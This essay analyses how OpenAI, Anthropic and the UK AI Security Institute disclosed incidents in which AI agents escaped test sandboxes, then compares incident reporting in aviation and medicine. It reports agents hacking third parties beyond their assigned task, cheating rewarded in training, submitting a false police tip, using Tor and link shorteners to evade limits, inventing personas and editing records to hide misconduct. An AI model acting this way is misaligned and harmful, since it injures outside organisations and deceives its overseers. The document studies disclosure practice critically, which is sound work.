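| A team sees an agent on the message board and the internet | About May 26 | August 26 | About 3 months |

Facts that Hugging Face also knew came out within days, while those that only OpenAI knew took one to three months. Some of this delay has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had to reconstruct weeks of activity by many agents, and a team that saw one odd agent in May could not have known what would follow. But on July 21 OpenAI's security staff already knew, without any investigation, that they had dealt with a serious compromise of the same type of software about two weeks earlier, and OpenAI's notice did not mention it.

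In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in August, when it wrote that agents used several Hugging Face users' access keys in May and that it had no evidence of a link to the July break-in. It put those facts in the longer technical report, so someone who read only the August summary post would not have known them.

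The number of other victims also grew. On July 28 OpenAI mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's exposed passwords. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). On September 25 OpenAI added that agents had posted 53 user-supplied images to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the total at more than 100 by early October.

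These figures don't all count the same thing, though they look like a series of forced admissions. The July figure covered misuse of passwords, while the later notices also covered what OpenAI calls "agent spam", unwanted posts on other people's sites. The total was likely to rise because OpenAI was still working through its data month by month, backwards from July. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* puts the amount of data at about 50 petabytes.

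The images are more awkward for OpenAI, which had said in August that the July events did not affect its customers' data. The September cases came from other activity in its research environment, so the August statement may have been accurate. But a customer who read it at the time would probably have felt safer than the facts justified.

### How the wording changed between July and August

The best evidence for the hype reading is OpenAI's notice of July 21, titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title does not reveal that one partner had attacked the other. On August 26, OpenAI published a summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside the technical report.

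| Subject | July 21 | August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" | A "warning shot" for OpenAI and for the world |
| The models' conduct | "hyperfocused on finding a solution" | "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" |
| The main model | "an even more capable pre-release model" | An internal model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" |
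| OpenAI's precautions | "a highly isolated environment" | Monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" |
| OpenAI's judgement of itself | Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | "this incident should never have occurred" |

OpenAI admitted in July that it had tested the models with reduced refusals and had intentionally left its usual safeguards off. It did not apologise, though Hugging Face, the victim, had told its own users on July 16 that it was sorry for any disruption. OpenAI also encouraged other security teams to apply for its trusted-access programme, which lets them use its models' hacking abilities for defence.

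The statement that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity was true of the alert on July 19. But it could easily mislead, because the team did not know that Hugging Face was a victim until the two companies exchanged information the next day.

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributed the change of tone to having first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models pursuing a goal by improper means. This is plausible, because its staff had also treated the compromise of July 5 as a security problem. The security reading was also convenient for OpenAI, because many security teams would pay for a model that is good at finding flaws, but a model that ignores its limits is hard to sell.

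In August, OpenAI still used the language of achievement. It called the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and wrote that its models were now "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several systems. But it added admissions that no advertiser would want. Most of the agents already had the answers they were looking for, but they believed the test would also check how they had found them, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents broke into another company "for no improvement on evaluation score".

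### Was it a marketing stunt?

Marcus Hutchins, who called the July notice PR first, wrote on LinkedIn that if he had committed criminal hacking, his press release would have been "written by lawyers, not my marketing team". Straight Arrow also quotes Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, who found the story too clean because "Both companies look great". OpenAI could display a frightening ability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote openness.

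Klonick wrote that "The apology doubles as an advertisement". Klonick argued that OpenAI had turned a real failure into a product demonstration, and that even the remedy helped sell its products, because the victim joined the trusted-access programme. Klonick also suggested that the story could advertise OpenAI's coming share offering, but gave no evidence that investors saw it that way.

Platformer columnist Casey Newton called the idea that the breach was a marketing stunt "ridiculous". OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked a partner, law enforcement was involved, and the company had not noticed for days. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Klonick quotes, said "the Hugging Face attack was not a marketing pitch you morons."

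Newton and Mowshowitz are right that the breach was not a stunt, if a stunt means a staged event. Hugging Face described an autonomous attack before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so OpenAI can't have scripted that description. The maker of the software store confirmed that its product had flaws. In the release notes for the repaired version, Willison counted eight flaws that the company credited OpenAI with finding, although some may have come from OpenAI's later review and not from the escape.

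Hutchins and Klonick objected to how OpenAI described the break-in. They did not say that OpenAI had staged it, and Klonick explicitly ruled that out. Newton also considered the objection to OpenAI's account, and doubted that any benefit from looking powerful could outweigh the risk of a model that nobody can control. That is a good reason for a company not to want such an incident, but it is little guide to how the company would describe one that had already happened.

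The complaint about how OpenAI described the incident is largely justified for its July 21 account. Calling the main model involved a "pre-release model" suggested that an even more powerful product was coming. A week later OpenAI corrected this, explaining that the model was a research prototype "never intended for public release". A company using the break-in to promote its next model would have been unlikely to volunteer that correction, and would have had little reason to reveal in August that its staff had let the test continue after an alert. By then OpenAI had also paused some of its training, an expensive step that a publicity motive doesn't easily explain.

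Hutchins may have underestimated the lawyers' role. OpenAI later reported that outside counsel had been a key partner in its response, though it did not say whether they had read the July notice. His claim about the effect is better supported, since several broadcasters repeated OpenAI's description and ABC7 put the word "unprecedented" in its headline. Johannes Klingebiel, the media researcher, told Straight Arrow that such storytelling works because "journalists are on deadline".

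OpenAI's documents offer almost no support for the lobbying reading. OpenAI did not ask for legislation in either the July notice or the August post. The clearest policy message in the July notice was a quote from Delangue, who said the incident proved that AI safety "will be solved in the open", a view that suits Hugging Face's business.

### Was it a failure of containment?

Security specialists focused more on the people who ran the models than on the models themselves. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, saw "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, of IANS Research, strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing laboratory and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Klonick, who quotes both, concluded that the models escaped "because someone left the door open".

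Guido's phrase covers two decisions that should be judged differently. OpenAI had turned off the filters and refusals that stop customers from using its models to hack. It had to do this to measure how well the models hack, and it admitted this from the start. It had also run the test without the automated monitors that check agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, although they would not have interfered with the measurement. When OpenAI disclosed this in August, its only explanation was that it had concentrated the monitors on other uses of its models.

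OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It has improved its methods since July, knowing what to look for, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors it could have used at the time would have worked. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On June 27, people who received an alert worked out roughly what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

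Klonick's image of an open door fits the sandbox less well, because the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. But agents had already taken control of the store once, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering it. None of this was public when Klonick wrote in July. The later evidence strengthens the case that OpenAI was careless, though more in supervising the agents than in building the sandbox.

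The test's design also made trouble more likely. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given the agents a very long time to work and no good way to give up.

OpenAI's experiments after the incident suggest that the set-up was a major cause. Giving a model the same instructions and surrounding software as its customers' models could reduce attempts to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks by a factor of more than 100.

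The model seems to have mattered too. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same tests, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data, but agents running the internal model found the main way in. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate. It also found that cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that some of it had been rewarded. The comparison between the two models is rough because they may not have run equally often, but it suggests that better security would have addressed only part of the problem.

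The agents' written reasoning also makes it hard to blame the set-up alone. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. Others had the same weak safeguards and saw the same message board but refused to join in, and one called what was happening there "clearly unethical".

### Did OpenAI say enough?

People who asked for more information in July, including the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, eventually got much of it. One question in Fortune's July article was how the model had rationalized its behaviour. OpenAI's August post quoted more than a dozen passages of the agents' reasoning and messages, including some in which they argued about what they should be allowed to do.

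Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the technical report corporate and short of new details, with "essentially no verbatim model reasoning" and no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. The complaint about model reasoning is fair to the report but overlooks the passages quoted in the accompanying post. The complaint about employees is more serious, because OpenAI's account of June 27 includes what the on-call staff advised but not why, who they were, or whether they consulted anyone.

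The June 27 alert is also easy to miss. It appears in one paragraph of the technical report's main text, but not in the report's table of key events, which jumps from June 26 to June 29, or in the August post's timeline of sixteen dated events. The post does admit that a team had noticed misconduct in late May, and journalists found the rest quickly. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) led with the missed warnings on the day the report came out. A company trying to hide the alert would have left that paragraph out, but OpenAI made no special effort to help readers find the most damaging fact.

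On September 29 the New York Times reported that, months before the break-in, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, says employees told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. It also reports that outside researchers had found weaknesses that let them read employees' internal messages and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI at first ignored their reports.

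The newspaper saw the emails, so there is good evidence that the employees gave the warnings. The claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on anonymous sources. The emails may not have predicted that agents would attack other companies, but they concerned the monitoring of tests, where OpenAI admitted a gap in August. OpenAI wrote then that "with the benefit of hindsight" early signals should have led to a faster response, but at least two employees had seen the gap before the breach.

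Gary Marcus had dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos as hype, but he took this incident seriously. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he called it the nightmare he had been predicting for three years, and he thought OpenAI should replace its management. His two positions are compatible because he distrusts the company in both cases, and they show that a sceptic of AI companies need not always think the danger is small.

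Marcus added that the "so-called rogue agents" had only done what they were programmed to do. This is partly right. OpenAI told the agents to hack, and its training had rewarded cheating, so the behaviour came from the company's choices. But their task was to attack test targets, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had asked it to exploit the target and "not external HF".

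The charge that OpenAI covered up what it knew is harder to settle than the charge of carelessness. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) made the cover-up charge about a related episode. In the Hugging Face case, the security staff knew about the compromise of July 5, the on-call staff knew about the message board in June, and executives had read the employees' emails. The public record does not show whether the people who wrote the July 21 notice knew any of this. If they did, they chose to describe a "highly isolated environment" after learning that agents had already escaped from it. Otherwise, the notice was an honest mistake by a company in which warnings did not reach many people, and Guido and Williams were closer to the truth than those who suspected a plan.

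## Late, partial and corrected disclosures read as cover-ups

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told the board, and told employees at a meeting that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. It reported that the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

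People who suspect a cover-up usually point to a delay like this one, but a delay can have several parts. The detection lag is the time from an event to its discovery. The notification lag is the time from discovery until the company tells those affected, and the publication lag is the time from discovery until the public finds out.

A company can't conceal an incident it doesn't know about, so a long delay before detection is not evidence of a cover-up, though it may be good evidence of carelessness. A long delay in notification or publication after detection can be evidence of a cover-up, because the company knew about the incident throughout.

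The public didn't learn of OpenAI's 2023 breach for more than 14 months, and then only because people talked to a newspaper. But OpenAI had told its employees about it at a meeting, which a company bent on secrecy would be unlikely to do. The executives probably thought the breach didn't concern anyone outside the company. Outsiders who worried that a foreign government could steal the same technology might have disagreed, but they didn't know about the breach.

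### Three incidents found in two days

Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in. The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On the first day, staff saw signs that Claude had reached the internet, and they stopped all such tests. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. On July 27 the company told Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, and contacted the three organisations that Claude had broken into. It told the public on July 30.

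The notification lag was three days, including a weekend, and the publication lag was six days. The detection lag was much longer. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before a two-day search found it.

Anthropic called this a "proactive review", although the same report says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. The report also says at one point that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, and Fortune (2026) repeated this about all of them. But Anthropic had managed to reach only two of the three, so it couldn't have known whether the third had detected it.

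### A fourth incident

On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident. The July search had relied on AI agents to find runs in which Claude might have been online, and it had missed some. Anthropic noticed this in August while collecting records for METR, the outside group that was to review the incidents. The missed runs included a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

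Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others of "similar or worse severity". The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, has the order wrong, because Anthropic had found all four before this wider search began.

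It is unclear when Anthropic learned of the fourth incident. Members of Congress wrote to the company on August 10, and it replied on August 24. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, discusses the three incidents from July but no fourth. In a second letter, on September 2, Representative Casar (2026) complained that the reply had not made clear whether those three were the only ones.

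The September report dates the discovery of the missed records to August but gives no date for the discovery of the January attack. That date would be more useful to a suspicious reader than anything else in the report. If Anthropic knew about the attack before August 24, it kept something important from Congress. If it found the attack in the last days of August or in September, staff may just have been checking it.

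### A different explanation

In July, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By August 31, the company blamed poor operational security, as well as its models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September report gave evidence for both model faults and renamed the first "biased reasoning".

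The evidence came mostly from re-running the models. Researchers edited the record of Claude Mythos 5's incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted the model partway through. It was more likely to mention possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

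The re-runs also undermined July's most reassuring finding. Anthropic had reported that its newest model stopped attacking after identifying its target as real, and said this was grounds for "cautious optimism". In most of the re-runs the same model kept going, so the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome". The July report had ended with four contrasts between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, mostly to Anthropic's advantage. September's findings weakened two of them, the newest model's good behaviour and the claim that the failure was mainly operational.

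Even so, the change of explanation is poor evidence of a cover-up. Anthropic had not yet completed these experiments in July, and its July report included evidence against its own explanation that someone trying to hide a fault in the models would have left out. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that publishing a malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company.

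A smaller change between the July report and the September summary deserves more suspicion. According to the July report, Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The September summary adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This would have been in transcripts that Anthropic already had in July, so finding it took no experiment. The investigators may have overlooked it in the rush, or left it out for the victim's sake. But a reader trying to judge how much damage Claude had done would have wanted to know about the deletion.

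News coverage also tends to miss corrections. The Next Web's article on the September report said the environment had accidentally given Claude false information "and the model believed it". This was the July explanation, which the September report had withdrawn.

### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic published its next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier ones.

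One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

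The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic told police about it on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it, and police called the delay "unacceptable". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), police added that their safeguards had limited the impact but did "not diminish the seriousness" of an AI posing as someone with knowledge of a homicide.

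Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on September 28. If so, it took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify them. The police fairly complained about the time taken in both "detecting and reporting" the incident. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, wrote that the company didn't inform them for months. This is true of the total delay, but many readers will take it to mean that Anthropic knew for months.

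Nine days is still a long time to wait before making a phone call. The police found the tip, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them where to look, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Until then, Anthropic presumably couldn't know whether detectives were following a false lead in a murder case. It may have been busy with the other incidents, but it had contacted the July victims within three days.

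The split between 72 days before discovery and nine days after it also depends on Anthropic's account. The police can confirm when the tip arrived and when the company told them about it, but only Anthropic's records can show when somebody there first noticed it. If an employee had noticed it in July, nearly all of the 81 days would be a delay in notifying the police, and the case would look like a cover-up. Nothing public suggests that this happened, but an outside reviewer should check the discovery date first because it is the most important date and the easiest to get wrong.

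### Withheld names

Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report "to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems, and at their request". It gave fewer details about each case for the same reason. It said it had notified every government agency involved and had briefed the White House.

The names of two of the organisations became public almost immediately. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a statement that described Anthropic's report as still to come, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them. Anthropic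 told the department on October 8, a week or two after finding the incidents.

The White House's AI task force called all this "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Anthropic could hardly meet that demand and also keep its promise to organisations that had asked for anonymity.

Security is a strong reason to withhold the name of the organisation whose server had a basic flaw, because the name might tell attackers where to look. It is a weaker reason in the case of a public tip form, which is supposed to accept messages from strangers. The other reason, that the organisations asked not to be named, is hard for outsiders to check because they can't ask an unnamed organisation whether it made that request.

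### The British institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in July, while testing Mythos 5 and six other models on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

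The agents acted between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They shut down all the runs within an hour. Later that day the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It notified GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its report on August 4.

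These lags are short partly because the institute was lucky. The alarm went off because the agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Nobody had built live monitoring for the test, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The institute admitted this, and also that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face had given a fairly clear warning four days before the agents began misbehaving. The institute is now auditing its past tests, so its count of incidents may rise too.

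A government body can present itself too favourably even when it has nothing to sell. The institute described the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although it had set up the conditions for the behaviour and failed to notice it for up to three days.

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17, so the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's. That is 3% of Sol's 35 runs and 21% of Mythos 5's 43. These percentages are rough because agents sometimes reused accounts and files left by earlier agents, and some runs had faulty instructions.

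Anthropic's July figures, six bad runs among 141,006, make such behaviour seem far rarer. The company did not report how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, so readers can't work out how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them.

### The lags compared

The table uses the disclosers' own discovery dates. It includes two cases from earlier years and the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI traced to its own models on July 20, 2026.

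| Case | Detection lag | Notification lag | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | Not public | Not public; staff heard by April 2023 | More than 14 months, ended by the press |
| Espionage campaign that used Claude, 2025 | Not public | Not public | About 2 months |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three incidents of July 30 | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days for the two victims it reached | 6 days |
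| Anthropic's fourth incident | 6 to 8 months | Not public; complete by September 9 | At most 39 days |
| UK institute's incident | Up to 3 days | Same day for authorities, within a week for GitHub | 7 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |
| Visa applications | 4 to 5 months for the first | About 1 to 2 weeks | About 1 to 2 weeks |

In Anthropic's 2026 cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the company is known to have noticed a problem, which points more to negligence than to a cover-up.

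However, the table can include only incidents that became public, so a successful cover-up would not appear in it. The one case that the company never chose to announce has the longest publication lag. OpenAI's posts on the German wiki might belong beside that case, but Reuters reported only that the company's leaders had known for weeks, which is too vague to tabulate.

The date of discovery also depends on whose knowledge counts. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents on the internet in late May, long before the security staff connected any agent with Hugging Face. A company that measures from when its leaders understood an incident can therefore report a shorter publication lag than a critic who measures from when an employee first saw something odd.

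### Speed and accuracy

Anthropic blamed the gaps in its first search partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Would it have done better to wait?

Waiting until the September report was ready would clearly not have been better for the victims. This comparison assumes one victim per incident and ignores the trouble Anthropic had in reaching one of them. Three of the four victims each waited three days after the discovery on July 24, and the fourth waited at most 47 days, until September 9. That is at most 56 days in total. If Anthropic had told nobody until the report was ready, each would have waited 47 days, for a total of 188. A company can also tell victims privately as soon as it finds them, whatever it decides about telling the public.

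Other laboratories benefit from early publication too. OpenAI's July 21 notice was misleading in places, but it led Anthropic to check its own records within two days. If OpenAI had waited until its August 26 technical report to disclose anything, Anthropic might have started 36 days later and could have kept running hacking tests with the same open connection in the meantime.

People remember the first version of a fast disclosure and may suspect a cover-up when the number of incidents rises. Speed explains only one of Anthropic's two July errors, the incidents its search missed. The other was its explanation of what Claude had believed, which a fast report did not need to include. Anthropic could have described the events on July 30 and written that it did not yet know why they happened. The UK institute took about as long to publish, and on the same question it wrote that its analysis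 "presents a mixed picture".

Anthropic could also have been clearer about what it had searched. A figure as exact as 141,006 sounds like a complete count. Casar asked in a letter which period, models and kinds of test the figure covered. Readers who knew its scope would have been less surprised by a fourth incident from January.

### Good reasons to wait

A company that has found an unfixed flaw in somebody's server has a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from the server's owner, who has to know about the flaw to fix it. A victim's request for silence can also justify a long delay in publication, but an organisation can make that request only after it learns what happened. Neither reason justifies a long delay in notifying the victim, so neither explains any of Anthropic's nine days of silence towards the Philadelphia police.

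An unfinished inquiry is a better reason to withhold an explanation of an incident than to withhold the fact that it happened. It can justify a short delay in notification, since a company should confirm that its model really did break in before alarming anybody. The justification is also temporary, and outsiders can check whether the company then delivers what it promised. On July 30 Anthropic promised to release a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident within a week. On September 2 Casar was still complaining that the company had withheld its logs, and on September 9 Anthropic announced the release of the transcript. Unless this was a fuller version of one already published, it was about a month late.

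### Whether companies look

There is some evidence that Anthropic did not look hard enough for incidents. The company admitted in its August 31 post that its spring security drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had staff available, since it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

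Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". That seems right for the July cases. The visa applications also support the complaint, because Claude submitted 19 of them in August, when the company was already tightening its hacking tests. Anthropic had looked hardest for the kind of trouble OpenAI had just had. In October it switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

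Neglect is more likely here than deliberate ignorance. A laboratory that wanted to stay ignorant would keep few records, but Anthropic had kept at least 481 million transcripts that investigators might demand to see. Anthropic also reported the January attack itself, though METR might have found it anyway.

A critic alleging a cover-up would need to show that somebody knew earlier. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed anything unusual before July 23, such as unexpected network traffic, and complained in September that the company had not answered. Anthropic had written in July that neither firm was "aware of this misconfiguration" until that week. That statement does not rule out that someone saw strange traffic earlier without knowing that a misconfigured test was causing it.

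## Incident reporting in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and public health

Anyone at Anthropic or its contractor who noticed strange network traffic before July 2026 might have kept quiet for fear of blame. Older industries have dealt for decades with the same fear, and with suspicion of people who do speak up.

### Aviation and the choice of recipient

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, those pilots told United, which warned its own crews, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

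The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. It promised not to punish most people who reported their mistakes, but aviation organisations mostly opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces some of the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions, whose contributors believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Pilots also had a reason not to report mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences.

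The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976, and has run ever since. The FAA had already offered leniency in 1975, so moving the reports to NASA probably made much of the difference. But the FAA also won over the main aviation organisations by agreeing to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of the database.

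FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles a report from, for example, a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude. NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. The programme doesn't protect those reports, so NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached. For other reports, an analyst may ask the pilot for more details, then removes anything that could identify the people involved. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that bears the pilot's name and returns it as proof of the report, without keeping a copy that could leak. NASA bars its analysts from also working for the FAA or an airline.

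Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written when he directed the system, distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Under "use immunity", the FAA may not use the report as evidence against anyone. Under "transactional immunity", it also waives the penalty if it learns of the violation in some other way. The pilot gets this waiver only if:

- the violation was accidental;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
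- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot reported it within ten days.

The waiver originally covered everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA tried to abolish it because he thought it hampered enforcement. After protests, the two sides settled on a narrower version. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver, but not without use immunity.

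NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In the mid-1990s, Reynard wrote that people admitted to human error in more than 70% of reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to someone who can't punish them.

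The number of reports is a much weaker measure of how dangerous flying is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA doesn't verify what people send in. The FAA adds that many incidents go unreported and that even senior pilots often misjudge how far they fell in turbulence. It advises against using the reports to measure trends. A rise is also hard to interpret. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes NASA welcoming a surge of reports in 2023, while Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* welcomed a fall in its own programme as a sign that safety measures were working, and both could be right. Likewise, a rising count of AI incidents could mean that models are getting worse or that laboratories have started looking for incidents.

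A single report can still be useful if it tells someone where to look. In 1979 an alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet. The airport didn't need to trust the pilot who complained, because it could inspect the runway.

A similar system for AI would suit near misses inside laboratories. With one in place, a member of the OpenAI team that saw an agent using the internet without permission in May 2026 could have told an outside body with no stake in the release schedule. That body could have warned other laboratories two months before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in would probably fall outside such a system, as accidents and crimes do in aviation.

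Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of American pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names could come from almost any of them. Only a few laboratories train the most powerful models, so a description of agents leaving each other notes in a software store might identify the company. It could also reveal to rivals how the company trains its models. Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards, since they may die in the next accident. Because the aviation system hides who filed a report, it shows how to get facts from insiders but not how to make the public believe a company's own announcement.

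### What candour cost a Michigan hospital

Hospitals have long feared that telling patients about mistakes would bring more lawsuits. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began investigating every claim against it. If it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation; otherwise it explained its reasons and defended itself. By February 2003 it had fully combined this approach with its patient safety work.

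*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. The first two rows of the table compare the months before July 2001 with those after February 2003. The other two compare the periods before and after July 2001. An encounter is an outpatient visit or a hospital stay.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
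| New claims per month, per 100,000 encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The hospital's total liability costs also fell by 59% relative to its revenue. But the study had no comparison hospital, and the researchers acknowledged that it couldn't show the programme caused the change. Michigan had limited malpractice damages in 1994, and claims were falling across the state during much of the period. Some of the researchers also worked for the health system. The safest conclusion, which the researchers also drew, is that the hospital adopted candour without its costs going up.

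The hospital also paid fewer claims, about 53 a year before the programme and 32 a year afterwards. A suspicious reader might think it was using friendly conversations to avoid paying people, and Kachalia and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had failed to disclose some errors. They also suggested more innocent explanations, including fewer injuries and patients who were satisfied with an honest apology. Patients and their lawyers may also have become more willing to believe the hospital when it denied an error, because it admitted others. Nobody tested this last explanation, but it fits the theory that a speaker's reassurances are more believable if the speaker also volunteers bad news.

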